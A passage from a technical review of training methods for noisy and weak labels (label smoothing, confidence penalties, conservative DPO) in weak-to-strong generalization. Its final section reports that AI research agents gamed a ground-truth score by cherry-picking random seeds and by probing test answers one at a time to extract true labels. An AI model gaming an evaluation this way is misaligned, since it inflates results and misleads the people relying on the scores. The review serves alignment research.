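Smoothing at 0.2 cut memorization by more than half. This is good evidence that smoothing reduces memorization at one training length, but the experiment didn't vary that length. Even without smoothing, the network had memorized fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ with 100 classes, the target for a mislabelled image still assigns 0.802 to the wrong class and 0.002 to the true class. A network with enough capacity would presumably learn this target eventually.

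These networks were also fairly small. Larger ones may have less to gain, since Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that larger networks lose little accuracy from fitting random labels. They note that theoretical analyses of shallow networks reach the opposite conclusion.

### Negative smoothing

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To Smooth or Not?* that when many labels are wrong, a negative smoothing rate, which moves labels away from the uniform distribution, can work better. At $\varepsilon = -0.3$ with three classes, a label of (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). These values are no longer probabilities, but they still work as a target in the loss.

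The reasoning is that random noise already smooths the labels. If a fraction $\eta$ of two-class labels flips at random, the average label for an input of class 1 falls from 1 to $1-\eta$, which is what smoothing at a rate of $2\eta$ would do. If $\varepsilon^*$ is the best rate for clean labels, the best rate for noisy ones is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon^* - 2\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

With $\varepsilon^* = 0.1$ and 20% of labels flipped, this gives −0.5. Positive smoothing is right only if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon^*/2$.

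The next table shows how a negative smoothing rate changes the gradients, using hard labels and a student that correctly gives class 1 a probability of 0.05. Positive values mean a push towards the true class.

| $\varepsilon$ | Push from a correct label | Push from a wrong label | Correct labels needed to balance one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.85 | No number is enough |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 19 |
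| −1 | 0.55 | −1.45 | 2.6 |
| −8 | 4.05 | −4.95 | 1.2 |

Even the correct labels pull this student back towards 0.1 when smoothing is positive. With a strongly negative smoothing rate, correct and wrong labels push about equally hard, much as they do under ELR with $\lambda = 1$.

Wei and colleagues compared many smoothing rates on images and on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The table gives test accuracy for the best positive and best negative rates they tried, with labels randomly changed to other classes.

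| Dataset | Wrong labels | Best positive rate | No smoothing | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 88.9 | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.2 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 54.3 | 48.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 41.6 | 38.1 | 46.5 |
| AG News | 10% | 87.0 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| AG News | 40% | 81.0 | 82.4 | 86.4 |

On the news articles, positive smoothing reduced accuracy at every noise level, while the rate from the formula recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise. The sign of the smoothing rate mattered less when the errors came from human annotators. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the best positive rate reached 82.8% accuracy and the best negative rate 83.0%, compared with 77.7% for cross-entropy on the leaderboard.

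Negative smoothing, though, makes the timing of training more important. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) shows that positive smoothing has a single optimum, while with a negative rate the target can lie outside the range of probabilities, so the gradient never vanishes. On CIFAR-10 with 20% class-dependent noise, Wei and colleagues got 19.7% accuracy when they used a rate of −0.4 from the start, but 89.6% when they switched to it after 120 epochs of plain cross-entropy. The 100 epochs after the switch used a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundred-thousandth of the initial one, so the result is weak evidence about longer training at a normal rate. A developer would still have to decide when to switch losses.

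The formula also assumes that errors are random and that the developer knows how common they are. In a group of inputs where the supervisor is wrong 60% of the time, $1-2\eta$ is negative and the formula gives a rate above 1, which reverses the labels. Reversing them would be the right correction, but the developer would need to know where the supervisor errs.

### The confidence penalty

A developer can also penalize confidence directly. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

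$$L = \mathrm{CE}(p,q) - \beta H(p)$$

The confidence penalty is the entropy term from soft bootstrapping with its sign reversed, so it pushes predictions towards 0.5. Pereyra and colleagues relate it to label smoothing because both add a KL divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution to the loss, but with the two distributions in the opposite order.

For two classes, the derivative is $(p-q) + \beta z\,p(1-p)$. With $\beta = 1$, the fixed point is 0.78 for a hard label of 1 and 0.71 for the weak label of 0.9. The penalty's own derivative is zero at 0.5, so it can't keep the student from crossing to the label's side. In the running example, it even speeds up the flip from the fourth step to the third, because it pushes the student towards 0.5, which the student has to pass as it moves from 0.3 towards 0.9.

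Pereyra and colleagues tested both methods on six standard benchmarks without added label noise. Four appear below. Lower scores are better except for BLEU, which measures translation quality.

| Task | Baseline | Smoothing | Confidence penalty | Best $\varepsilon$ | Best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Language modelling, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
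| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Speech recognition, phoneme error | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Neither method was consistently better, but smoothing was much easier to set, which is an advantage when there are no true labels to tune on. The best smoothing rate was 0.1 or 0.2 on all four tasks, while the best $\beta$ varied by a factor of 25.

Pereyra and colleagues also suggest making the penalty weak early in training and strong near convergence, or applying it only once entropy falls below a threshold. Either version would let the student learn quickly at first but would add another setting.

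### Lowering confidence and raising it

Smoothing lowers the student's confidence and the auxiliary confidence loss raises it, yet researchers credit both with resistance to wrong labels. They resist in different ways. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (2017) describes smoothing as damping the label and adding a uniform prior. The confidence loss adds the student's own answer instead. For a weak label of 0.9, the targets are:

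| Loss | Target if the student says class 0 | Target if the student says class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Confidence loss, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Smoothing limits how strongly the student fits any label, right or wrong, which may reduce how much a memorized wrong label harms its predictions on other inputs. The confidence loss changes which answer the student fits, so the student can keep a correct answer on a mislabelled input. However, the student can also keep a wrong answer that a correct label could have corrected under smoothing.

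Label smoothing can be combined with the confidence loss. If a developer smooths the weak labels at 0.2 before applying the confidence loss, the mixing weight needed to preserve a student's answer falls from 0.44 to 0.39 for a weak label of 0.9, and from 0.50 to 0.44 for a hard label. Smoothing the combined target instead would leave these thresholds at 0.44 and 0.50. No known published work tests either combination.

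Lowering a model's confidence is a drawback if the developer later wants to use that confidence. In experiments with noisy labels by Lukasik and colleagues, a smoothing rate of 0.1 slightly reduced calibration error, from 0.111 to 0.108, but a rate of 0.2 raised it to 0.156. As its title indicates, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* is about a related problem, in which a model should answer only when it is sure enough.

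### Weak labels that are already soft

Smoothing mainly gives hard labels a finite fixed point, which soft labels already have. On two-class tasks, smoothing at 0.2 would turn weak labels of 0.6 and 0.99 into 0.58 and 0.89. This could help if the supervisor is overconfident, for instance if the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right only 82% of the time, but it wouldn't change which answer has the higher probability.

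Hardening the labels before smoothing them would be worse, because confidences of 0.6 and 0.99 would both become 0.9. The labels would no longer show the student which answers the supervisor was less confident in. Wu and Sahai likewise conclude from their analysis of tasks with several labels per input that a weak supervisor's logits are worth using when available.

In a related experiment, Lukasik and colleagues trained an image network on labels with 20% random noise, then trained a second network of the same size on the first one's soft predictions. Smoothing those predictions at 0.1 made no real difference on CIFAR-100 (63.98% to 63.83% with ResNet-32, and 64.31% to 64.50% with ResNet-56). On CIFAR-10 it seemed to add 5 to 9 points. However, the CIFAR-10 accuracies they report without smoothing are identical to those of networks trained directly on the noisy labels, so the apparent gain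 may not be due to smoothing. Smoothing the labels used to train the first network worked at least as well in all four comparisons. In weak-to-strong training, this corresponds to smoothing the supervisor's training labels instead of the student's.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of uniform label smoothing on weak-to-strong students. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that shrinking weak labels towards 0.5 hurt students trained with cross-entropy. Their runs were short, so part of the harm may reflect slower learning from the softened labels, and a longer run might give a different result.

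Two weak-to-strong methods have similar aims but don't smooth labels uniformly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* smooths a weak label across related questions, which can move it to the other side of 0.5, whereas uniform smoothing never does. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* has the weak model answer each question ten times and filters out questions with inconsistent answers, leaving the confident labels unsmoothed.

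### Smoothing in preference learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For each answer, it computes the log of the ratio between the model's probability for that answer and a fixed reference model's. Subtracting the rejected answer's log ratio from the preferred answer's and multiplying by a constant $\beta$ gives the reward margin $m$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns a logit into a probability. DPO is therefore cross-entropy with a hard label of 1 and $m$ as the logit, so the loss doesn't limit how large the margin can grow.

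Conservative DPO smooths that label. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives the loss as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{preferred}, \text{rejected}) + \varepsilon\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected}, \text{preferred})$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed probability that the label is flipped, which is half the smoothing rate used above. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, so the margin settles at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$.

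With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on the margin is 2.2. This limit is loose at $\beta = 0.1$, where the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one can still grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, although that growth is spread over all the words of two long answers. The limit also constrains only the difference between the two answers, and *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that DPO-style training can make both of them less likely.

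Conservative DPO never reverses a preference label if $\varepsilon$ is below one half, as with smoothing any two-class label. It also weakens wrong labels only a little. *ROPO* (2024) notes that DPO gives the largest gradient weight to the labels that most contradict the model's current preferences. If the model prefers the rejected answer with a margin of −3, the gradient towards the label has a weight of 0.95 in plain DPO and 0.85 in conservative DPO.

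*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives the conservative loss as an upper bound on the exact loss for labels that flip at random. The exact loss is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. Its gradient with respect to the margin would have a magnitude of only 0.26 in this case, so it is far better at resisting labels that the model confidently disagrees with. But it has no finite optimum, so with enough training an unconstrained margin would still follow the label.

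All these versions need a value for $\varepsilon$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes conservative DPO as using the noise rate. For a weak supervisor, this is its error rate, and measuring it requires true labels. If the supervisor supplies a probability for each pair, the developer can use those probabilities instead of a single $\varepsilon$, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes.

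Newer methods treat some preference pairs differently from others. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, penalize overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and report that their method is consistently more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants. *PLC-DPO* (2026) addresses pairs whose label should be reversed or treated as having no direction, which smoothing cannot do.

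Here too, no known published experiment trains plain and conservative DPO well past the usual length and compares how much each declines. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse noisy preferences for a family of losses, but only over a finite number of steps, because this is closer to how language models are trained in practice.

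## Supervisor errors learned early, and settings tuned on true labels

The auxiliary confidence loss and ELR help only if the student's early answers are right. But a weak supervisor's errors may be as easy to learn as the task itself, and the student may then never have an early period of right answers to preserve.

Each regularizer also has its own settings, which researchers have mostly chosen with the help of true labels. A developer doing weak-to-strong training would not have those labels.

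### When the supervisor's rule is as easy to learn as the true one

Suppose each film review has two yes-or-no features. One gives the review's true class, and the other gives the supervisor's answer, which might depend only on whether the review contains words of praise. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 reviews, the weak labels match the supervisor's feature on all 100 but the true feature on only 70.

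Features and labels are coded as +1 and −1, and the weights start at zero. The first update changes each feature's weight in proportion to the number of labels it matches minus the number it doesn't, which is 100 for the supervisor's feature and 70 − 30 = 40 for the true one. The student therefore gives the supervisor's answer on the 30 disputed reviews from the first step.

The true feature can dominate early only if the inputs vary more along it. If its values are +c and −c, its weight grows c times as fast, and each unit of weight changes the output c times as much. Its early influence is then 40c² against 100, so c² must be above 2.5. For a supervisor with accuracy $A$, the variance of the true feature must be more than $1/(2A-1)$ times that of the supervisor's feature:

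| Supervisor's accuracy | Variance ratio the true feature needs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.25 |

Even a feature that meets this condition may not dominate for long. With a ratio of 4, a supervisor with 70% accuracy, and the gradient flow used earlier for linear regression, the student is right on every disputed review until $t = 0.28$, then switches to the supervisor's answers. The weight on the supervisor's feature reaches 95% of its final value at $t = 3.7$. If training ended there, the switch would come 8% of the way through the run. The confidence loss normally raises α over the first 20%, so it would reach full strength after the student had switched.

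### Simulated errors of equal accuracy

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of supervisor error matters. In one experiment, they used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's internal features, here from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family run on SciQ science questions. Each supervisor used only the first $k$ features. It was trained on 10,000 examples with true labels, then used to assign hard labels to another 13,000. The students used more features, so they could reproduce their supervisors exactly.

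| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Answers of a probe with fewer features | Little or no more accurate than the supervisor |
| True labels with random flips, at the same accuracy | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Answers of a 300-feature probe, plus random flips | About as accurate as the 300-feature probe |

In the first case, students agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the supervisors' errors. They did so despite the software library's default penalty on weights, which is light. Agreement stayed slightly below 100%, probably because of that penalty and the limited data.

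The third case shows that a student's gains can be misleading, because the student removed the random flips but kept the probe's systematic errors. If the probe were right 80% of the time and the flips lowered label accuracy to 70%, a student with 80% accuracy would beat its labels by ten points without correcting any of the probe's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to real weak labels during fine-tuning. The students then reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early on, but their final performance did not improve.

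A second experiment used the language tasks. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels and flipped some of them until the accuracy equalled that of a real weak supervisor. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random;
- on the longest inputs;
- on the shortest inputs;
- where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident;
- where that strong model was most confidently right.

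They compared these labels with the supervisor's own. All six sets were equally accurate, but the students' accuracy varied widely. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often went through the familiar phase of good generalization before they learned the supervisor's errors. They learned errors on the longest inputs much faster. When students were trained on labels with random flips, their generalization often improved throughout training.

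Length is a simple property that a language model can learn quickly, so this result fits the two-feature calculation. The test described earlier, in which the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, is an extreme case of the same problem.

### Models that can predict human mistakes

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how big a problem imitation will be. Their students had not learned in pretraining to predict the mistakes of small language models, and the larger students copied those mistakes less. A future model trained on a lot of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. If people then label its training data, their errors could be among the easiest patterns for it to learn.

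Burns and colleagues suggest that regularization could matter more in such a case, since their own students fit the weak labels poorly to begin with. That would be a reason not to dismiss weight decay or dropout because of their negative results. But the known methods might still not help. A weight penalty suppresses the components along which the inputs vary least, and a salient human error would not lie along those. A loss that relies on the student's early answers would help little, because few of those answers would be correct.

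The true task may also have been unusually salient to the students that Burns and colleagues trained. Simple science questions like those in SciQ probably appear in the pretraining data, whereas a superhuman model may have knowledge that no human text states directly. To check this, they used two DINO image models, which had never seen class labels in pretraining. They trained linear probes on the models' features, using labels that AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave to 40,000 ImageNet images.

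| Student | Supervisor | Student | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so a student's pretraining doesn't need to include the task. The experiment doesn't resolve the other worry, because there was no particular reason to expect AlexNet's mistakes to be easy for the DINO models to predict.

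### A bias that more data does not remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that plain weak training can leave an error that no amount of data removes. They assume that a pretrained model's answers are a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as a desirable and an undesirable persona. Alignment should change how often each concept appears, but not the answers within it. The supervisor has learned the new frequencies, but its answers within each concept are biased.

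They represent weak training as a least-squares fit to two sources at once, the weak labels and the pretrained model's original answers. If α is the weight on the original answers, the fit tends towards

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's answer} + \alpha\times\text{pretrained model's answer}$$

This is soft bootstrapping with the pretrained model's answers instead of the student's current ones. The student's error is the same weighted average of the two models' errors. Proposition 3.1 gives a lower bound on the student's expected squared error in terms of the two biases, so the error generally does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

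Suppose the right answer is 10, the pretrained model gives 8 and the supervisor gives 9. Every mixture of the two is off by at least 1. If the supervisor gave 11, α = 1/3 would produce exactly 10. But that α cancels the errors only on inputs where they have the same ratio as in this example, and finding the right α requires knowing the true answers.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs have the same distribution before and after alignment.
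- The answers are numbers that come from a mixture of regressions.
- The two sources supply equally many examples.
- The student's outputs change smoothly with its parameters.
- The student can closely represent the weighted average, and it reaches the best fit as the data grow without limit.

The last assumption excludes early stopping. The formula has no term for training length, so the result doesn't apply to a student that stops training before it has learned the supervisor's bias. The assumption also excludes students that can't represent the supervisor's errors.

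Squared error is also a stricter standard than accuracy. A target of 0.45 for an input of class 0 is biased as a probability, but it still gives the right class. The confidence loss uses this leeway when it hardens predictions, and regression has no equivalent leeway.

Somerstep and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on answers from four smaller models to teach it a persona. Training directly on these weak labels made its answers less accurate. Having a strong model rewrite the labels first preserved accuracy, but the student only partly adopted the persona. A third procedure, which sorted the strong model's own answers into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak labels, preserved accuracy and taught the persona. This approach suits a toy problem with two distinct personas, but Somerstep and colleagues say its general form may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical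 reasoning.

### The settings that take the place of the stopping time

Even when training has a good early phase, the regularizer helps only at the right strength. Each setting below has no useful effect at one extreme and does harm at the other.

| Setting | Lowest value | Highest value | How researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty μ | The student ends up copying the supervisor | The student learns nothing from the labels | Calculated from the noise level and the size of the true weights, known because the data were simulated |
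| Mixing weight α | Plain cross-entropy | The weak labels have no effect | Tuned on smaller models and 8 datasets |
| Warm-up for α | The student's first guesses become permanent | The student can learn the supervisor's errors first | Fixed at 20% of training |
| Threshold for hardened predictions | Every example counts as class 1 | Every example counts as class 0 | Set at the median of each batch, to fit balanced classes |
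| ELR strength λ | Plain cross-entropy | The student only reinforces its own past answers | Tuned on separate validation sets |
| ELR averaging rate β | The target is just the current prediction | The target hardly changes | Tuned on separate validation sets |
| Smoothing rate ε | The labels stay as they are | Every label is a uniform guess, so the student learns nothing | Several rates compared by test accuracy |

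Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they measured students against true labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the resulting bias, they never used the full GPT-4 model for tuning, and they set aside most of the datasets. They describe the reserved share as "most" in one place and "about half" in another. They tuned on 8 of the 22 datasets, which leaves 14, or 64%. Their reported median PGR for the confidence loss covers all 22, including the 8 used for tuning. They give no reason for using a higher α of 0.75 on the largest students.

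The median threshold also depends on true labels, though less obviously, because it assumes balanced classes. Burns and colleagues balanced them by discarding examples from the larger class whenever it exceeded 55% of a dataset, which requires knowing the true classes. A developer with unlabelled inputs could balance only the supervisor's answers.

Liu and colleagues report that ELR is quite insensitive to its settings. That holds for moderate values, but not for the extreme values of β discussed earlier.

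A developer could instead tune on held-out weak labels. Like weak-label stopping, this would often work when the supervisor's errors are random but would favour imitation when they are systematic. It would then push μ, α and λ towards zero whenever the regularizer keeps the student from copying those errors.

### Carrying over a setting or a step count

The remaining option is to tune a regularizer's settings, or just the number of training steps, on tasks that have true labels, then reuse the tuned values on tasks that don't. No known published experiment directly compares these two approaches, so the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

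The best evidence for carrying over a setting comes from the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues tuned it on smaller models, yet it gave its largest gains with the largest students and improved results on most of the 22 datasets. But the supervisors, students and tasks were similar to those used for tuning. In the later tests with open models, an α of about 0.5 had less consistent effects. In the experiments with simulated errors, the benefit of each method also depended heavily on the type of error.

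The right setting can also depend on the accuracy of the weak labels, which the developer doesn't know. Burns and colleagues tried training students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. A filter tuned on a poor supervisor would therefore not help with a better one.

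The decline starts earlier when the gap between student and supervisor is large, so a step count tuned on a pair with a small gap could be too high for a pair with a large one. It could also be too high if the new supervisor's errors are easier to learn.

In the linear example with two directions, the input variance $\lambda$ is 1 for the true pattern and 0.1 for the supervisor's error. Suppose a developer tunes either a stopping time or a penalty on this task, then uses it on a second task where the error has $\lambda = 0.3$ and is therefore easier to learn. The table compares the student's mean squared error under the two methods.

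| Method | Original task | New task, setting carried over | New task, setting tuned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at $t = 2.1$ | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.178 |
| Penalty of 0.3, trained to convergence | 0.116 | 0.303 | 0.250 |

Using the old value lowers performance by about 0.05 with either method. The penalty is therefore no safer than stopping here, and the stopped student still performs better.

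The penalty does have one advantage over a fixed number of steps, which is that it sets an endpoint for training that doesn't depend on the learning rate. If the new run used the same number of steps at twice the learning rate, the stopped student would in effect train until $t = 4.2$ and its error would rise to 0.513, while the penalized student's error would stay at 0.303. A developer who knows both learning rates can correct for this by halving the number of steps, although the correction is less exact with optimizers that rescale their updates.

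The confidence loss has both kinds of setting. An α of 0.5 means much the same thing on every balanced two-class task, but the warm-up length is measured in steps, so reusing the whole schedule on a task where students learn the supervisor's errors sooner carries the same risk as reusing a stopping time.

### Methods selected by a true-label score

In the automated-researcher study by Wen and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then searched for better training methods and reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from those labels each time.

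Some of their methods are elaborate relatives of the losses discussed here:

- One reached a PGR of 0.62 with uneven label smoothing. It measured how much the loss on each example fell during training, and smoothed the labels of the 40% with the smallest fall.
- Another reached 0.78 by combining each weak label with the untrained strong model's own preference, weighted by an estimate of how often the supervisor errs on similar examples. It then updated these labels twice using the student's predictions.
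- A third reached 0.68 by training for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate.

All three have numerical settings that the agents could tune using the score, and in the third these include the training length. The agents could therefore do something close to stopping training based on ground truth, and could tune all the other settings on ground truth too.

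When many students are scored and the best is kept, luck also raises the result. Suppose 100 trained students are equally good, but chance moves their measured accuracies by a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about 2.5 points above the average, which adds 0.25 to PGR if the gap is 10 points. Wen and colleagues saw agents exploit this deliberately by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Other agents changed the answer to one test question at a time and inferred the true label from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become a validation set. They found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

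Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, states that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. The score of 0.97 may therefore reflect a real improvement on that dataset, but it doesn't show how well the method would work elsewhere. To find out, the team moved the two best methods to mathematics and coding:

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
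|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | Not stated | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method lost half its PGR on code but still did about twice as well as the human-tuned baseline there. The second-best method relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model could do much less on code than on mathematics. Wen and colleagues allowed new hyperparameters for each dataset, so the test shows that a method can carry over to a new dataset but doesn't show whether the same settings would work.

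The score already included data from sources that the training set did not cover, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on such test sets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the results on entirely new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, have agents optimize several safety benchmarks together, though on a task other than weak-to-strong training.

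Wen and colleagues also tested the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences for helpful answers. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the tested method as the most effective, but if the technical report is right, nobody has yet tried the method that reached 0.97 at that scale.

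Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's preferences. When they prompted the untrained model to choose between two answers, its preferences were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. They suspect that a better prompting method, such as having the model reason before choosing, might have elicited more of its knowledge.
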